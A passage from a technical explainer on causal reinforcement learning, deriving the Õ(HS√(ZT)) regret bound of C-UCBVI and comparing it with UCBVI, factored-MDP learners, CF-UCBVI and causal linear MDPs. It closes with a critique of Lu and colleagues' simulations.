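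The agent could recalculate less often. Azar and colleagues note that UCBVI can wait for enough new observations before it updates its policy, without changing how its regret grows. The same should be true of C-UCBVI, but each update would still go through all the interventions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their bandit paper. They aim to reduce the amount of data needed, and they contrast this with research on combinatorial bandits, which also deals with huge sets of actions but assumes that the learner has an efficient method for finding the best action. With very many interventions, C-UCBVI would also need such a method, for instance one that uses how the marginals depend on the individual features.

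### Why regret is at most Õ(HS√(ZT))

Lu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of C-UCBVI is

$$\tilde{O}\left(HS\sqrt{ZT}\right)$$

apart from terms that don't grow with T. Their proof first shows that the agent's values are optimistic. It then bounds regret by the sum of the bonuses, and finally bounds that sum by counting visits.

**The bonus covers the estimation error.** After N visits to a pair (s,z), add up the absolute differences between the S estimated probabilities and the true ones. A standard inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ', the total is at most

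$$\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(2/\delta')}{N}}$$

Lu and colleagues choose a small enough δ' for each pair and episode that all these statements hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. No value exceeds H, so the error in the expected value of the next state is at most H times this quantity, and the bonus is larger than that.

The inequality requires every visit to (s,z) to be a draw from the same distribution, whatever intervention led to it. Screening off guarantees this. If pushy copies of Email 1 left subscribers cold while pushy copies of Email 2 left them warm, the estimate would settle on a mixture of the two that depends on how often the agent sent each email, and more data would shrink the bonus without reducing the error.

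**The values are optimistic.** The next claim is that V_h(s) is at least the true best value V*_h(s), for every state and step. The proof works backwards. After the last step both are zero. Now suppose the claim holds at step h + 1, and let q*_h(s,z) be the value of a pair under the best policy. If q_h(s,z) has reached the cap H, it is at least q*_h(s,z), because no total reward exceeds H. Otherwise,

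$$q_h(s,z) - q^*_h(s,z) \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} \left(\hat{P}(s'|s,z) - P(s'|s,z)\right) V^*_{h+1}(s') + b(s,z) \;\ge\; 0$$

The first inequality replaces the agent's values at step h + 1 with the true best values, which by assumption are no larger. The second holds because the bonus is at least as large as the estimation error.

So every q is at least its true value. The agent averages the q values using the true marginals, so every Q is also at least its true value, even for interventions the agent has never tried. The same holds for V_h(s), the highest of these Q values, so the argument can be repeated for step h−1. If the marginals were wrong, the agent could give a good parent assignment too little weight. It could then score an intervention below its true value and might never try it.

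**Regret is at most the sum of the bonuses, plus noise.** As with UCBVI, the regret of an episode is at most the agent's optimistic value V_1(s) minus the true value of the policy it followed. Comparing the two one step at a time shows how this gap builds up. At each step of the episode it grows by at most

- three times the average bonus of the chosen intervention, Σ_z P(z|s,a) b(s,z), and
- a noise term, because the next state is random and may be better or worse than average.

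The agent added one of the three bonuses itself. The other two cover the estimation error, which Lu and colleagues split into two parts, as Azar and colleagues did. One bonus would be enough for both parts, since the inequality for the probabilities holds for any values between 0 and H, but this changes only the constant. The noise terms have mean zero, and with high probability their sum over T steps is at most 2H√(TL).

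**Expected and actual parent values nearly agree.** The regret bound now contains an average bonus for each step, weighted by the marginals. But only one parent assignment occurs at each step, and only the count for the pair containing it goes up. If the agent sends Email 2, the average bonus is 0.2 times the bonus for emails that aren't pushy plus 0.8 times the bonus for pushy ones, regardless of which kind the subscriber sees.

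To count visits, the proof has to replace the average bonus with the bonus of the pair that occurred. Given everything that happened earlier, the difference between the two is zero on average. A running total of such differences is called a martingale. If every difference is at most c in size, Azuma's inequality implies that the total after T steps is at most c√(2T log(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. In this proof c is 7HL√S, the bonus after a single visit, so the replacement adds at most 7HL√(2STL).

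The calculation also requires the agent to know the true marginals. If Email 2 seemed pushy to 60% of subscribers and the agent believed 80%, the differences would no longer average zero, and the errors could grow in proportion to T instead of √T.

**Counting visits produces the √Z.** What remains is the sum of the bonuses for the pairs that occurred. The counting argument for UCBVI applies here too, except that the T visits are spread over SZ pairs instead of SA. The sum of 1/√N over all visits is therefore at most about 2√(SZT). (The agent updates its counts only between episodes. This makes the sum larger by at most a constant factor, plus a term that doesn't grow with T.)

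The part of the bonus that doesn't depend on N is 7HL√S. Multiplying it by 2√(SZT) gives 14HLS√(ZT). One factor of √S comes from the number of states in which the agent has to learn, and the other from the cautious bonus.

The assumption that there are few parent values matters only for this count. In the running example, the agent visits each of the 64 pairs about 390 times on average over 25,000 steps. If it counted visits to its 512 state-action pairs instead, each would get about 49, and the average bonus would be √8 ≈ 2.8 times as large.

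The proof treats the first visit to each pair separately because the bonus formula divides by N, which is still zero. Each of these visits adds at most H√S to the regret bound, or HS√S × Z in total. This total doesn't grow with T.

The full bound on the regret, leaving aside the small correction for delayed counts, is then

$$3\left(14HLS\sqrt{ZT} + 14HL\sqrt{2STL} + HS\sqrt{S}\,Z\right) + 2H\sqrt{TL}$$

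The second term in the brackets combines the drift for pairs the agent has already seen with a similar drift for new pairs. Ignoring logarithms, the first term is the largest for large T and gives Õ(HS√(ZT)). The number of interventions A doesn't appear in any of the terms or in the logarithm L. The estimates must be accurate for every pair (s,z), and the exact marginals then make every intervention's score optimistic without any further condition.

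## How the number of interventions affects regret

The regret bound for C-UCBVI does not contain A, so extra interventions don't raise it as long as the parents stay the same. But it contains a factor of HS where the best bound for UCBVI has only √(HS). If A is small, this larger factor can outweigh the benefit of having Z in place of A.

Lu and colleagues conclude that C-UCBVI outperforms standard algorithms as long as Z ≤ A, but their bound supports this only for a comparison with UCRL2, the older algorithm. C-UCBVI's bound of HS√(ZT) is lower than the √(HSAT) bound of UCBVI with the refined bonus only if HSZ < A, as squaring both bounds and dividing by HST shows. The other conditions follow in the same way.

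| Structure-blind learner | Regret bound | C-UCBVI has a lower bound if |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | HS√(AT) | Z < A |
| UCBVI, simple bonus | H√(SAT) | SZ < A |
| UCBVI, refined bonus | √(HSAT) | HSZ < A |

If every feature and every parent has ℓ values, then A = ℓ^N and Z = ℓ^p, so SZ < A exactly when N − p > log_ℓ S. If the state also consists of variables with ℓ values each, log_ℓ S is the number of state variables, so the agent must be able to set more variables than there are parents and state variables combined. To beat the refined bound, it needs another log_ℓ H variables.

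### Ten features and six features

If three parents have three values each, then Z = 27. With S = 50 and H = 10, SZ = 1,350 and HSZ = 13,500. The table shows the factor that multiplies √T in each bound, without constants and logarithms, for different numbers of three-valued features.

| Features N | Interventions A | UCBVI, simple | UCBVI, refined | C-UCBVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 729 | 1,909 | 604 | 2,598 |
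| 7 | 2,187 | 3,307 | 1,046 | 2,598 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 5,728 | 1,811 | 2,598 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 9,920 | 3,137 | 2,598 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 17,183 | 5,434 | 2,598 |

With ten features, the C-UCBVI bound is 6.6 times lower than the simple UCBVI bound and 2.1 times lower than the refined one. With six features, the C-UCBVI bound is higher than both, although there are 27 times as many interventions as parent assignments.

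The constant in front of the main term is 42 for C-UCBVI and 30 for refined UCBVI, which reduces C-UCBVI's advantage from a factor of 2.1 to about 1.5. C-UCBVI also has larger logarithmic terms, which could eliminate the remaining advantage. With 15 features, the factor is 33, so the constants no longer matter much.

In the six-feature case, C-UCBVI has a lower bound than refined UCBVI for roughly the first eight billion steps. This is because the full bound that Azar and colleagues prove for refined UCBVI includes a term H²S²A, which hardly grows with T but is about 182 million here. But the bound for MVP, the algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, is H√(SAT), which has a factor of 1,909 from the start, so C-UCBVI has no proven advantage over the best structure-blind learner at any T.

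### What the comparison leaves open

These are all upper bounds, and actual regret can be much lower. In the running example, S = Z = 8 and A = 64, so SZ equals A. The bounds for C-UCBVI and simple UCBVI are therefore the same, and the refined bound is lower by a factor of √5. C-UCBVI still had less regret than UCBVI in the experiment.

In the worst case, UCBVI does not do much better on causal MDPs than its bound suggests, even though they are a special kind of MDP. In their bandit paper, Lu and colleagues construct causal bandits on which the regret of standard UCB comes arbitrarily close to the order of √(AT). Liu and colleagues' lower bound for agents without the marginals is the full √(AT).

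The same can happen in an MDP with many states. In the hard MDPs of Domingues and colleagues, an action at a leaf of the tree leads to either a good or a bad state. This is a causal MDP with Z = 2 if a single binary parent determines which state follows, the tree branches in two, and the episodes are long enough to reach its leaves. UCBVI still has to try every action at every leaf to find the one with slightly better odds of reaching the good state, while an agent that knows the marginals already knows those odds.

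An agent that knows S, H, A and Z can tell in advance which algorithm has the smaller regret bound. It could also compute both algorithms' optimistic values for each action and use the lower one. If the causal assumptions hold, both values are at least the true value with high probability, so the lower one is too. The regret should then satisfy both bounds, up to constants. With six features, such an agent would keep the UCBVI guarantee and might also reduce its regret by using the parent values.

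### Where the extra factors come from

The extra √S comes from the bonus, which covers the errors in all S next-state probabilities together. The bonus is therefore large enough for the worst case, in which every state whose probability the agent overestimates has value H and every state whose probability it underestimates has value 0.

Suppose the 50 next states are equally likely and the agent has visited a pair (s,z) 900 times. Each estimated probability is typically off by about 0.004, and the sizes of the 50 errors add up to about 0.19. Multiplying this sum by H = 10 gives 1.9. But if the values of the states are fixed, the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. The error in the expected value of the next state then has a standard deviation of at most 5/√900 ≈ 0.17.

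The agent calculates the values it uses from the same data, so they are not fixed. Azar and colleagues correct for this, and their correction contributes to the H²S²A term. With pairs (s,z) in place of (s,a), the corresponding term would be H²S²Z, or about 6.8 million in both examples.

The extra √H arises because the C-UCBVI bonus is modelled on the simple UCBVI bonus rather than the refined, variance-based one. A variance-based bonus should work here too, because although the parent values add randomness in a causal MDP, the variance of the next state's value, given s and z, is still only one part of the variance of the total reward.

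With both improvements, C-UCBVI should have a regret bound of Õ(√(HSZT)) for large T. It would beat refined UCBVI whenever Z < A, as Lu and colleagues stated. Its bound would be smaller by a factor of √(A/Z), which is 5.2 with six features and 47 with ten. C-UCBVI therefore probably shows no advantage with six features because its bonus is cautious, not because of a limit on what causal knowledge can do.

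### A lower bound in Z

No algorithm can guarantee regret below √(HSZT) on every causal MDP, up to constant factors. To see why, suppose each of the three parents copies a different feature and the remaining features have no effect. The agent can then produce any of the 27 parent assignments at will. This is still a causal MDP because the agent sets the features, not the parents themselves.

In this case the marginals are all zeros and ones, so the agent knows which assignment each intervention produces, but not how that assignment affects the next state. Seeing the parent values afterwards gives it no new information, because it could already predict them. The problem is therefore an ordinary MDP with Z actions, and any ordinary MDP with 27 actions can take this form.

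The lower bound for ordinary MDPs therefore applies, with Z in place of A:

$$\Omega\left(\sqrt{HSZT}\right)$$

Knowing the rewards doesn't help the agent, because only the good state gives a reward in every hard MDP. Domingues and colleagues require the tree to have a depth of at most H/3. With 27 branches at each state, the tree needs only two levels below the root to hold 50 states, and H = 10 allows three.

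If there are more parent assignments than interventions, the agent can directly choose at most A of the assignments. The same argument then gives a lower bound of Ω(√(HSAT)), which is the rate for learners that ignore causal structure. A guarantee that depends only on these counts can therefore improve on that worst-case rate only if there are fewer parent assignments than interventions.

The proven regret bound of C-UCBVI is higher than this lower bound by a factor of √(HS), which is about 22 in the two examples and 6 in the running example. No later work appears to have closed this gap. In a causal bandit, H and S are both 1, so this factor is also 1. Liu and colleagues note that a lower bound of Ω(√(ZT)) for causal bandits matches the regret bound of C-UCB up to logarithmic factors.

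### When Z overstates the problem

The lower bound uses interventions that produce completely different parent values. The marginals of one intervention are often a combination of the marginals of others, in which case the agent has less to learn than Z suggests.

In the earlier one-parent example, three emails interested customers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5. Suppose the purchase also depends on whether the customer reads the email on a phone or a computer. Half of customers use each device, regardless of which email they receive and whether it interests them. The purchase now has two parents, and Z = 4.

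| | Interested, phone | Interested, computer | Not interested, phone | Not interested, computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Email 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Email 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The third row is 0.6 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. An email's expected reward is an average weighted by these probabilities, so the expected reward of Email 3 is the same combination of the expected rewards of Emails 1 and 2. If Emails 1 and 2 lead to a purchase with probabilities 0.66 and 0.26, the probability for Email 3 is 0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.50. The agent can calculate this without knowing how phone users differ from computer users.

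Liu and colleagues call the number of independent rows in such a table, d, the dimension of the space that the marginals span. In this example, d is 2 however many emails there are. If the device also influenced interest, d could rise to 3, which is still less than Z.

The dimension d can't exceed Z or A. If a doctor has 59,049 possible combinations of blood values but only 20 treatments, d is at most 20. Adding parents to make screening off more believable can therefore increase regret by less than you would expect from the increase in Z.

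Causal bandits with known marginals are linear bandits, meaning that each action has a known list of numbers and its expected reward is a sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The marginals are the known numbers, and the rewards R(z) are the unknown weights. The agent can ignore the parent values it sees, treat the difference between the actual and expected reward as noise, and use linear bandit algorithms unchanged.

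Liu and colleagues use one named phased elimination, which repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a small set of actions whose marginals represent those of all remaining actions well.
2. Take each of these actions a planned number of times.
3. Estimate the rewards R(z) by least squares.
4. Predict the reward of every remaining action from its marginals, and drop the actions that are clearly worse than the best one.
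5. Start again with a phase about twice as long.

The set in step 1 needs at most 4d log log d + 16 actions. For d = 27 this is about 145, even if there are 59,049 interventions to choose from.

The regret of this algorithm is at most of order √(dT log(AT)). The number of interventions, A, has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm. Over a million rounds, going from 729 interventions to 59,049 raises the bound by about 10% if d stays the same. If the best action beats every other action by at least Δ, the regret is also at most of order d log(AT)/Δ, a bound that grows only logarithmically with T.

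The dimension d is smaller than the number of interventions only when some marginal is an exact linear combination of the others, so d can be large even when the marginals are similar. Suppose there are 27 interventions and 27 parent assignments. Each intervention produces its own assignment with probability 0.1 and otherwise draws one of the 27 uniformly at random. No marginal is a linear combination of the others, so d = 27. Yet choosing the wrong intervention adds at most 0.1 to the regret per round, because any two interventions lead to the same distribution of outcomes 90% of the time.

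Eldowa and colleagues use a measure called the capacity, which is only 0.1² × 26 = 0.26 in this example. Ignoring logarithms, their regret bound is about ten times smaller than the one based on d, and they prove a lower bound of the same order. Their learner achieves the smaller regret bound by using the outcomes it observes, which the reduction to linear bandits discards.

**Causal MDPs.** A similar reduction exists for MDPs. Lu and colleagues assume that a known list of d features describes each pair (s,z), and that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. (Here d is the number of features, not the dimension of the marginals.) Averaging the features using the marginals gives a linear MDP, for which an existing algorithm has regret Õ(√(d³H³T)). This bound grows faster than linearly in d.

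With a list of six features and H = 10, the factor in front of √T is 465, compared with 2,598 for C-UCBVI. Without such a list, the agent can use one feature for each of the 1,350 pairs, but the factor is then about 1.6 million. The linear approach helps only if someone knows a short list of features that describes how states and parent values interact.

### What still grows with A

C-UCBVI still has to store and search all the interventions. With ten features, its table of marginals has 50 × 59,049 × 27 entries, or about 80 million probabilities, which take up around 640 megabytes at eight bytes each. Each additional three-valued feature triples the table, so it takes up about 155 gigabytes with 15 features and about 38 terabytes with 20.

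With ten features, each C-UCBVI update takes about 800 million multiplications, because the agent goes through this table H times. UCBVI would need up to 1.5 billion because it averages over 50 next states for each action instead of 27 parent assignments. But UCBVI can skip any action it has never tried in a state, since all such actions have the same value, H. C-UCBVI has to calculate a value for each untried action because those values differ.

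If the marginals follow no pattern, the agent has to check every entry in the table, because any entry it skips could belong to the best intervention. A simple causal graph can shrink the table and also shorten the search. If each of the three parents depends on the state and only one feature, the agent has to compare only the 27 combinations of the three features that affect the parents. If each parent depends on two features of its own, the agent has to compare 729 combinations. If every parent depends on all ten features, it may again have to compare all 59,049 interventions.

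## Causal structure compared with factored structure

C-UCBVI avoids the extra regret that comes from having many interventions, but its regret bound still grows in proportion to the number of states, S, which gets large quickly when the state has several components. For example, a patient with ten organs, each in one of three conditions, has 59,049 possible states. Factored MDPs are an older way to handle such problems, and they sometimes reduce the regret that comes from having many actions too.

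### Factored transitions and scopes

In a factored MDP, each component of the next state depends on only a few components of the current state and action, which are called its scope. In *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, Osband and Van Roy (2014) give the example of a production line where only a machine's direct neighbours can influence it over a single time step.

Suppose the state has m components, and component i has S_i possible values. Write x for the state and action together, I_i for the scope of component i, and x[I_i] for the values in that scope. Then

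$$P(s'|s,a) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P_i\left(s'_i \,|\, x[I_i]\right)$$

The product means that, given the state and action, the components change independently of each other. X[I_i] is the number of combinations of values the scope can take.

A line of ten machines, each of which is running, slow or broken, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. If the agent chooses one of two speeds for each machine, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 actions, and UCBVI would have to learn a next-state distribution for each of about 60 million state-action pairs. But if each machine's next condition depends only on its speed, its current condition and the current condition of its neighbours, its scope has 2 × 27 = 54 combinations, or 2 × 9 = 18 for a machine at either end. The agent then has only 468 distributions to learn, each over three outcomes.

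Osband and Van Roy's paper contains the first near-optimal regret bounds for factored MDPs. One of its algorithms, UCRL-Factored, adapts UCRL2 to use the scopes. The other, PSRL, draws a random MDP that fits the data before each episode and follows the best policy for that MDP. In terms of the episode length H, the regret is at most of order

$$\tilde{O}\left(H\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{S_i\,X[I_i]\,T}\right)$$

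The bound depends only on the sizes of the components and their scopes, not on S or A. The agent has to know the scopes in advance, but not any probabilities. C-UCBVI, by contrast, needs the marginals as well as the identity of the parents.

The savings are in data, not necessarily in computation. Osband and Van Roy point out that finding the best policy for a factored MDP can take exponentially long even when the MDP has a short description.

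In practice, components often depend slightly on others outside their scopes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls an MDP weakly coupled if each component depends strongly on a few others and only weakly on the rest. A learner can then ignore the weak dependencies, which introduces some error but leaves less to learn. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) analyses this trade-off in terms of the number of samples needed to find a good policy, not regret.

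### F-UCBVI

The factor √S_i in the bound comes from treating estimation errors too cautiously, as does the extra √S in the bound for C-UCBVI. *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Tian, Qian and Sra, 2020) removed the √S_i with F-UCBVI, a version of UCBVI for factored MDPs.

F-UCBVI counts how often each combination of values in a scope has occurred and estimates each component's transitions separately. It multiplies these estimates to get probabilities for the whole next state, then runs value iteration with a bonus. If N_i is the count for component i and L is a logarithmic term, the bonus is

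$$\sum_{i} H\sqrt{\frac{L}{2N_i}} \;+\; \sum_{i<j} 2HL\sqrt{\frac{S_iS_j}{N_iN_j}}$$

The terms with a single N_i are ordinary UCBVI bonuses, one per component. The cross terms, which contain two counts, are necessary because errors in different components interact. Suppose a state has value only if two machines are both running. Each will be running with probability 0.5, but the agent estimates 0.6 for both. It overestimates the chance that both are running by 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. Either error alone would cause an overestimate of 0.05, so their separate effects total 0.10. The remaining 0.01 is the product of the two errors, 0.1 × 0.1.

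Each error shrinks like 1/√N, so their product shrinks like 1/N. The sum of 1/N over N visits grows only logarithmically, and the cross terms therefore add little to regret in the long run. Early on they are large and drive much of the exploration. The regret of F-UCBVI is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(H\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{X[I_i]\,T}\right)$$

With a single component this is the bound for UCBVI with the simple bonus.

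Tian and colleagues also give a variance-based algorithm, F-EULER, which replaces the factor H in the regret bound with √H. They prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, when every component has at least three values and depends on itself and on at least one action variable, as in the production line. This lower bound doesn't hold for every structure. For example, if actions don't affect the state, an agent that knows the rewards can act optimally without knowing the transitions. The best possible rate for an arbitrary set of scopes is still an open problem.

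### Why neither structure implies the other

Lu and colleagues argue that factored MDPs and causal MDPs suit different kinds of prior knowledge. In their main example, a change of diet or sleep affects almost every organ, so a doctor can't assign each part of a treatment to one part of the body.

Suppose a patient's state consists of five organs with three conditions each, and each organ's next condition depends on itself and one other organ. The doctor sets eight treatment variables with four levels each, so A = 4⁸ = 65,536. If all eight variables affect every organ, every scope contains the whole treatment, and X[I_i] = 9 × 65,536. Factoring the state helps a little, but √A remains in the bound. If the treatment acts only through two blood measurements with three levels each, Z = 3² = 9, and C-UCBVI's bound contains 9 where the other learners' bounds contain 65,536.

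In the production line, by contrast, each speed affects its own machine directly, and no intermediate variable summarises the ten speeds. An engineer could treat sensor readings of the speeds as parent variables, but there would be 2¹⁰ possible combinations of readings, as many as there are actions. C-UCBVI would gain nothing from the causal structure and would still have its extra factor of √S.

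The table shows the factor that multiplies H√T in each bound.

| Learner | Patient | Production line |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI, simple bonus | 3,991 | 7,776 |
| F-UCBVI | 3,840 | 67 |
| C-UCBVI | 729 | 1,889,568 |

Both approaches can be described with a causal graph. A graph with arrows from the current state and action variables to the next state variables gives a factored MDP, as Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*. The causal MDP adds a layer of observed variables between the action and its outcomes.

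That layer can matter even when the state has a simple structure. Suppose an email interests half of customers. An interested customer becomes loyal with probability 0.9 and, independently, willing to shop with probability 0.9. For an uninterested customer, both probabilities are 0.1. Overall, half of customers become loyal and half become willing to shop. A factored learner that doesn't condition on interest multiplies these figures and predicts that 25% of customers will be both. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41%. No amount of data will correct the prediction, because interest is a common cause of both components, which are independent given interest but not given only the email.

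A problem that factors once the parent values are known therefore need not be a factored MDP in the usual sense. The figure of 3,840 for the patient favors F-UCBVI because it relies on the organs changing independently given the treatment. That would usually be false if the blood measurements vary at random.

Some problems contain both kinds of action. A hospital might use local treatments, such as eye drops, as well as dietary changes that work through the blood. Lu and colleagues suggest estimating the effects of local actions with factored methods and the effects of the other actions through their parents.

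### CF-UCBVI, which uses both structures

In a causal factored MDP, each state component depends on a few other state components and on the parent values:

$$P(s'|s,z) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P_i\left(s'_i \,|\, s[I_i], z\right)$$

Here the scope I_i contains only state components, and S[I_i] is the number of combinations of their values. The intervention doesn't appear in any scope, since it acts through z.

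CF-UCBVI, the algorithm that Lu and colleagues propose for this case, differs from C-UCBVI in what it counts:

1. For each component i, it counts how often the scope values s[I_i] and the parent values z have occurred together, and which value of the component followed.
2. It estimates each component's transition probabilities from these counts, and multiplies them to get P̂(s'|s,z).
3. It adds one bonus per component, 7HL√(S_i/N(s[I_i],z)), to the value of the pair (s,z). If any component's combination has never occurred, the pair gets the maximum value, H.
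4. It averages these values over the marginals to score the interventions, exactly as C-UCBVI does.

The regret is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(H\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{S_i\,S[I_i]\,Z\,T}\right)$$

The derivation follows the one for C-UCBVI. Component i has S[I_i] × Z combinations to count, so the sum of 1/√N over T visits is at most about 2√(S[I_i]ZT). The bonus contributes a further factor of √S_i. Summing over the components gives the bound, which reduces to HS√(ZT) when there is only one component.

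CF-UCBVI needs no cross terms because its bonus covers the errors in all of a component's probabilities together. The total error in a product of distributions is at most the sum of the total errors in its factors, so one bonus per component is enough. In the patient example, covering the errors together introduces a factor of √3 per component, compared with √243 in C-UCBVI.

The patient's factor falls from 729 with C-UCBVI to 78 with CF-UCBVI, and the production line's falls from about 1.9 million to 2,637. The production line's factor is still far above the 67 of F-UCBVI because z enters every component in full, so each machine's estimates depend on all ten speed readings, nine of which are irrelevant to it. Giving each component its own parents would reduce this factor to about 117, and the proof should carry over.

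The running example has three binary state components, each of which depends on its own current value and on z. The table compares how much the four algorithms have to learn. For F-UCBVI, it assumes that each component's scope contains the component's own value and the intervention.

| Learner | Distributions to learn | Unknown numbers | Factor multiplying H√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI, simple bonus | 8 × 64 = 512 | 3,584 | 22.6 |
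| F-UCBVI | 3 × 2 × 64 = 384 | 384 | 33.9 |
| C-UCBVI | 8 × 8 = 64 | 448 | 22.6 |
| CF-UCBVI | 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 | 48 | 17.0 |

CF-UCBVI has 1/75 as many numbers to learn as UCBVI, but its regret bound is only 25% lower. F-UCBVI has 1/9 as many as UCBVI, yet its bound is 50% higher than UCBVI's. The bounds for the factored algorithms add up a separate worst case for each component, and with only three binary components this sum offsets most or all of the benefit of having fewer numbers to learn. If each binary component depends only on itself and the intervention, F-UCBVI's bound drops below UCBVI's once there are seven components.

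### The causal linear MDP

Factoring isn't the only way to deal with a large state space. Another is the linear approach from the previous section, which Lu and colleagues call the causal linear MDP. If φ(s,z) is the known list of f features for the pair (s,z), then

$$P(s'|s,z) = \langle \phi(s,z), \mu(s')\rangle, \qquad R(s,z) = \langle \phi(s,z), \omega\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The weights μ(s') and ω are unknown. Such a model arises, for example, if customers react to an email in one of f ways, and the agent knows how likely each reaction is for every pair (s,z) but not what each reaction leads to.

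The features of an intervention are the average over the marginals:

$$\psi(s,a) = \sum_z P(z|s,a)\,\phi(s,z)$$

LSVI-UCB, the existing algorithm for linear MDPs, fits the value of each action as a linear function of its features and adds a bonus for feature directions in which it has little data. Its regret is Õ(√(f³H³T)), regardless of S, Z and A. It also doesn't need to observe the parent values, because ψ already incorporates the marginals.

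In the running example, the factor in front of √T is 58 with three features and 125 with five, compared with 113 for C-UCBVI and 85 for CF-UCBVI.

### The simulations

Lu and colleagues compared UCBVI, F-UCBVI, C-UCBVI and CF-UCBVI in randomly generated environments with three features, three binary parents and between two and five binary state components. For each state and intervention, they drew the marginals uniformly from all distributions over the eight parent assignments. For each component, they randomly drew the probability of each next value given its current value and z. C-UCBVI and CF-UCBVI received the exact marginals. Each algorithm ran for 5,000 episodes, and the results are averages over ten runs.

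| | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation 1 (H = 5) | Nothing; regret over time | Lowest regret for CF-UCBVI, then C-UCBVI, F-UCBVI and UCBVI |
| Simulation 2 (H = 2) | Values per feature rose from 3 to 7, and A from 27 to 343, with Z fixed at 8 | C-UCBVI and CF-UCBVI stayed level; F-UCBVI and UCBVI got worse; same order at every A |
| Simulation 3 (H = 2) | State components rose from 2 to 5, and S from 4 to 32 | C-UCBVI got much worse; CF-UCBVI and F-UCBVI changed little; F-UCBVI had the highest regret of the three |

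The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give a table of values. In the first simulation, the curve for UCBVI is almost a straight line, so its regret per episode was about the same at the end as at the beginning. The third simulation leaves UCBVI out for this reason.

The paper describes the set-up of the first and third simulations inconsistently. For the first, the text gives four values per feature, or 64 interventions, while the caption gives three, or 27 interventions. The text also gives three state components, but a later passage gives two. The running example uses 64 interventions and three state components. For the third simulation, the text gives three values per feature and the caption gives two, which would mean A = 8, the same as Z. The 2021 and 2022 versions of the paper contain the same discrepancies.

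The second simulation is the most direct test of the theory. As the theory predicts, adding interventions made no visible difference to the learners that count parent values. But the environments were built to satisfy all five premises, and the exact marginals gave the causal learners a large head start. The simulations don't show how much of the causal learners' advantage would remain if they had to estimate the marginals.

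The comparison with F-UCBVI has a different weakness. F-UCBVI assumes that the state components change independently given the state and the intervention, but in these environments they are correlated because the same random parent values affect all of them, as with loyalty and willingness to shop in the email example. The marginals also depend on the whole state, so each component's next value depends, through the parents, on the current values of all the others, even though its scope given z contains only itself.

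Lu and colleagues don't report which scopes they gave F-UCBVI. If they used each component's own value and the intervention, its model couldn't become accurate with more data, which may partly explain the higher regret they attribute to its lack of causal knowledge. If the caption of the third simulation is right, the number of interventions can't explain F-UCBVI's higher regret there, because with A = Z = 8 it has exactly as many distributions to learn as CF-UCBVI.

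Another uncertainty is which bonuses the experiments used, because the paper doesn't specify them. The size of a bonus strongly affects regret, so the ranking could depend on that choice. The published bonuses for C-UCBVI and UCBVI are far too large for an experiment of this length. UCBVI would need over 20,000 visits to a single state-action pair before its bonus fell below the cap of 5. F-UCBVI would need about 600 visits to each combination, so it is the only one of the four algorithms that could realistically learn anything with its published bonus. An oversized bonus would also produce the nearly straight curve for UCBVI.

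A smaller issue is that the rewards may exceed the maximum of 1 that the algorithms assume. The paper describes adding up one random reward between 0 and 1 for each state component, so three components could give a total of 3 per step, and it doesn't mention rescaling.

### Why the bounds predict a different order

The next table shows the factor multiplying H√T for three of the settings in the second simulation, assuming three state components.

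| Interventions A | UCBVI | F-UCBVI | C-UCBVI | CF-UCBVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 14.7 | 22.0 | 22.6 | 17.0 |
| 64 | 22.6 | 33.9 | 22.6 | 17.0 |
| 343 | 52.4 | 78.6 | 22.6 | 17.0 |

With 27 interventions, UCBVI has the lowest bound of the four algorithms but had the highest regret. With 64, its bound ties with that of C-UCBVI, which had lower regret in the simulation. F-UCBVI has a higher bound than UCBVI in every row but had lower regret every time. In the third simulation, going from two to five state components raises the factor for C-UCBVI from 11 to 91. With 27 interventions, the factor for F-UCBVI rises only from 15 to 37, but F-UCBVI still had more regret than C-UCBVI at five components.

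An upper bound has to hold for the worst possible MDP, and these random environments were much easier. Two interventions whose marginals are drawn at random over eight parent assignments share 8/15 (53%) of their probability on average. Every intervention can produce every assignment, so C-UCBVI collected data on all eight whichever intervention it chose, and the wrong intervention often led to the same parent values as the right one. In the hard MDPs used to prove the lower bounds, the agent learns about the best action only by finding and trying it.

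The bound for C-UCBVI is also looser than the one for UCBVI, so comparing the two makes C-UCBVI look worse than it probably is.

The average number of observations per distribution is a cruder measure, but it matches the regret ranking in the first simulation better. If 25,000 steps are spread evenly, each distribution gets about 49 observations in UCBVI, 195 in F-UCBVI, 391 in C-UCBVI and 1,563 in CF-UCBVI, and regret was lower for the algorithms with more observations. But this measure isn't reliable either, because with 27 interventions and three state components, F-UCBVI would get more observations per distribution than C-UCBVI, and it still had higher regret.

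Each learner was sensitive to the quantities its bound implied. More interventions raised regret for UCBVI and F-UCBVI but not for the causal learners, and more state components raised it far more for C-UCBVI than for CF-UCBVI. The bounds are a poor guide to which learner will have the lowest regret on a particular problem, especially when their factors differ by less than about tenfold. They are probably reliable for a difference as large as the one between 67 and 1.9 million on the production line.

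### Later tests

No one seems to have independently replicated these simulations or tested C-UCBVI on a real marketing or medical problem. The closest later experiments use other algorithms and other kinds of causal knowledge.

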